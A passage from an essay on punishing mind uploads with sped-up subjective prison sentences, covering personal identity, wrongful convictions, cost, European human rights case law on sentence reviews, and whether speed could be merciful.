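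Roache warns that when we call a punishment humane, we may often mean only that it's familiar. Davies partly agrees that standards can change. He admits he has no principle for separating a severe but fair punishment from torture, and thinks a prison term of several present-day lifetimes could become permissible if everyone lived much longer. So the same sentence might be less extreme for an emulation whose neighbours all expect to live for 100,000 subjective years than for a human whom the state uploads in order to punish them.

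### Who serves the sentence, and who comes home?

If the offender starts out as a human, the upload might be a different person, a problem Roache raised in the first post. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the murderer is still alive in the original body, while a newly created mind begins 1,000 years in prison for a crime it only remembers committing. If the scan destroys the brain and the upload isn't the same person, the state has executed the murderer and then punished someone who didn't commit the crime.

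If an upload deserved the sentence because it has the murderer's memories and character, then a technician who made a thousand uploads would create a thousand people who each deserved 1,000 years. It's hard to believe that one murder could justify a million years of imprisonment. This problem doesn't arise if the murderer was already an emulation at the time of the crime, as long as the state runs that emulation and not a second copy.

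Even if the upload is the right person to punish when the sentence begins, it may become a different person before the sentence ends. Corrections1's *Punishing inmates with eternal life in ‘artificial hell’* reprints a part of the Aeon interview where Roache describes the idea that a body lasting 1,000 years holds a succession of persons. Someone who committed a crime at 40 might, strictly speaking, be a different person at 940, and most of us would think it unjust to keep punishing them. The same applies to an upload that experiences centuries of punishment, even if less than a day has passed outside.

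A prisoner with an extended lifespan would be released to find everyone they knew dead, unless their family had extended their lives too. A sped-up prisoner would return to a family who had seen them that morning, but for the prisoner, 1,000 years would have passed. They would have lost all their relationships and might not remember their children's names.

### Mistakes and money

If new evidence clears a prisoner ten years into a thirty-year sentence, the court can spare them the other twenty. With the sped-up sentence, evidence found the next morning would come too late to spare them any of the punishment. The state could still compensate them, which it can't do after an execution. It could also restore a copy of the prisoner saved before the sentence, so that nobody remembered the punishment, but somebody would still have lived through it.

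Small technical errors would matter too. At k = 1,000,000, a technician who ended the sentence an hour late would add 114 years to it. As with appeals and inspections, running the prisoner more slowly would leave more time for corrections. But even at k = 100, when the sentence would take ten calendar years, the prisoner would live through about two subjective years each calendar week.

Roache's first post mentions that the upload would be much cheaper than keeping a prisoner alive for 1,000 calendar years. The Long and Short puts the cost of a British prisoner at over £30,000 a year. At that price, thirty years cost about £900,000 and 1,000 years would cost £30 million. For the upload, another 1,000 years would take another nine hours of computer time. This would mostly remove the financial reason a government has to ask whether a longer sentence is worth it.

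Cost isn't a strong restraint on long sentences even now. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* reported in 2014 that the number of Americans serving life sentences had more than quadrupled since 1984, to 160,000, although taxpayers paid for every year of them. This is a reason to worry about what would happen if the extra years were nearly free. A legal limit on sentences would be a better restraint than cost, and it would matter much more in that case.

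### Extreme sentences in European law

Such a limit already exists in Europe. English courts can impose a whole life order, a life sentence without parole, which is harsher than the sentences Daniel's killers received. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that three prisoners' whole life orders breached Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading punishment.

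States may still impose life sentences, and may keep people in prison for as long as they remain dangerous. But prisoners must have a prospect of release, and must know from the start when their sentence can be reviewed and what they must do to be considered for release. The Court left the timing of the review to each state, but noted clear international support for a first review within 25 years.

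Two judgments from April 2026 show that both the length of the wait for a review and the way the state counts it matter. In *Éberling and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the Court ruled that making prisoners wait 40 years for a review breached Article 3. The Court also found a breach in *Antonov v. Estonia* (2026), where the law allowed a review after 25 years but a new conviction restarted the count, so the prisoner's review would have come 50 years after his life sentence began.

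None of these judges had to decide whether to count years by the calendar or by the prisoner's subjective time. The table shows when each period would end if it were counted in subjective time.

| Subjective period | Calendar time at k = 1,000 | Calendar time at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | about 9 days | about 13 minutes |
| 40 years | about 15 days | about 21 minutes |
| 50 years | about 18 days | about 26 minutes |
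| 1,000 years | 1 year | about 8 hours 46 minutes |

The upload's sentence would never be reviewed if we count calendar years, because it would end about 25 years before the first review was due. If we count subjective years, the first review is due after 13 minutes of calendar time.

The Court's reasons in *Vinter* support timing reviews in subjective years. It argued that the grounds for holding someone can weaken during a long sentence, and that without a review a prisoner can never atone, however much progress they make. An upload reforms and atones in subjective time, so a review scheduled by calendar time would miss the changes it is meant to detect.

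A government might have a good legal argument that *Vinter* doesn't apply, because it is about life sentences and the upload is due for release this evening. But the Hungarian prisoners also had something to wait for, and the Court decided that forty years was too long to wait. If the wait is measured in the prisoner's subjective time, 1,000 years must be far too long. In *Vinter*, the Court also accepted that a grossly disproportionate sentence would breach Article 3, though it expected such cases to be rare.

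The rule against ill-treatment depends partly on time as well. Judge Stéphane Pisani, who dissented in *Éberling*, quotes the Court's usual test, that treatment must reach a minimum level of severity. Whether it does depends on all the circumstances, including how long the treatment lasts and its physical or mental effects. Nine hours alone in a cell would normally fall far short of that minimum, but 1,000 years alone would surely reach it.

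Because mental effects count separately, a court that used calendar time could still condemn the upload's sentence, or the pill, if it left the prisoner mentally damaged. The pill lasts one night by either measure of time, so a court would have to consider its effect on the prisoner.

### Speed as mercy

Speeding up a prisoner could also make the punishment kinder. Roache finds it "quite horrifying" that we lock up some people when they are very young and never let them out alive. She thinks it would be better for them and for society if technology could achieve the aims of punishment humanely in a short time. Her example is a drug that makes offenders feel intense remorse and empathy for their victims, but speeding up an ordinary sentence might have some of the same advantages.

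Suppose a court sentences the mother of a six-year-old to ten years in prison. In a human prison, she comes out when her child is sixteen. If she is an emulation running at about k = 3,650, she serves ten subjective years in a day, and her child is still six. The child, who did nothing wrong, loses a day with her instead of most of a childhood. She also keeps her friends and might keep her job.

On the objective-time view, the court has let her off almost completely, but on the subjective-time view she serves all ten years, and the mercy is that less has changed outside by the time she is released. Unlike an ordinary reduction in sentence, speeding up a prisoner can spare her family a long separation without reducing the time she experiences in a cell.

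The drawback for her is ten years of separation from a child she could have seen on visiting days. Serving the sentence more slowly, over thirty calendar days, would help. Her child could visit for four hours a day, and the prison could slow her to k = 1 for those hours and run her at about k = 146 between visits. She could then spend an hour with her child every month of her own time, for ten years, and still be home within a calendar month.

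The arrangement works only if the sentence is fairly short in her own time. After ten years, she would need some time to reconnect with a child for whom only a month had passed, and after 1,000 years she might not remember who the child was.

Roache suggests that offenders could perhaps choose between prison and the remorse drug, and courts could also let offenders choose whether to serve their sentence sped up. This seems fair for an emulation. But a human mother would have to agree to be uploaded first, and if she believed that uploading would kill her, she would be choosing between dying and missing the next ten years of her child's life. Judges would also need to keep the sentence at ten years, since twenty may not seem much worse to them once they know that she will be home within the month.
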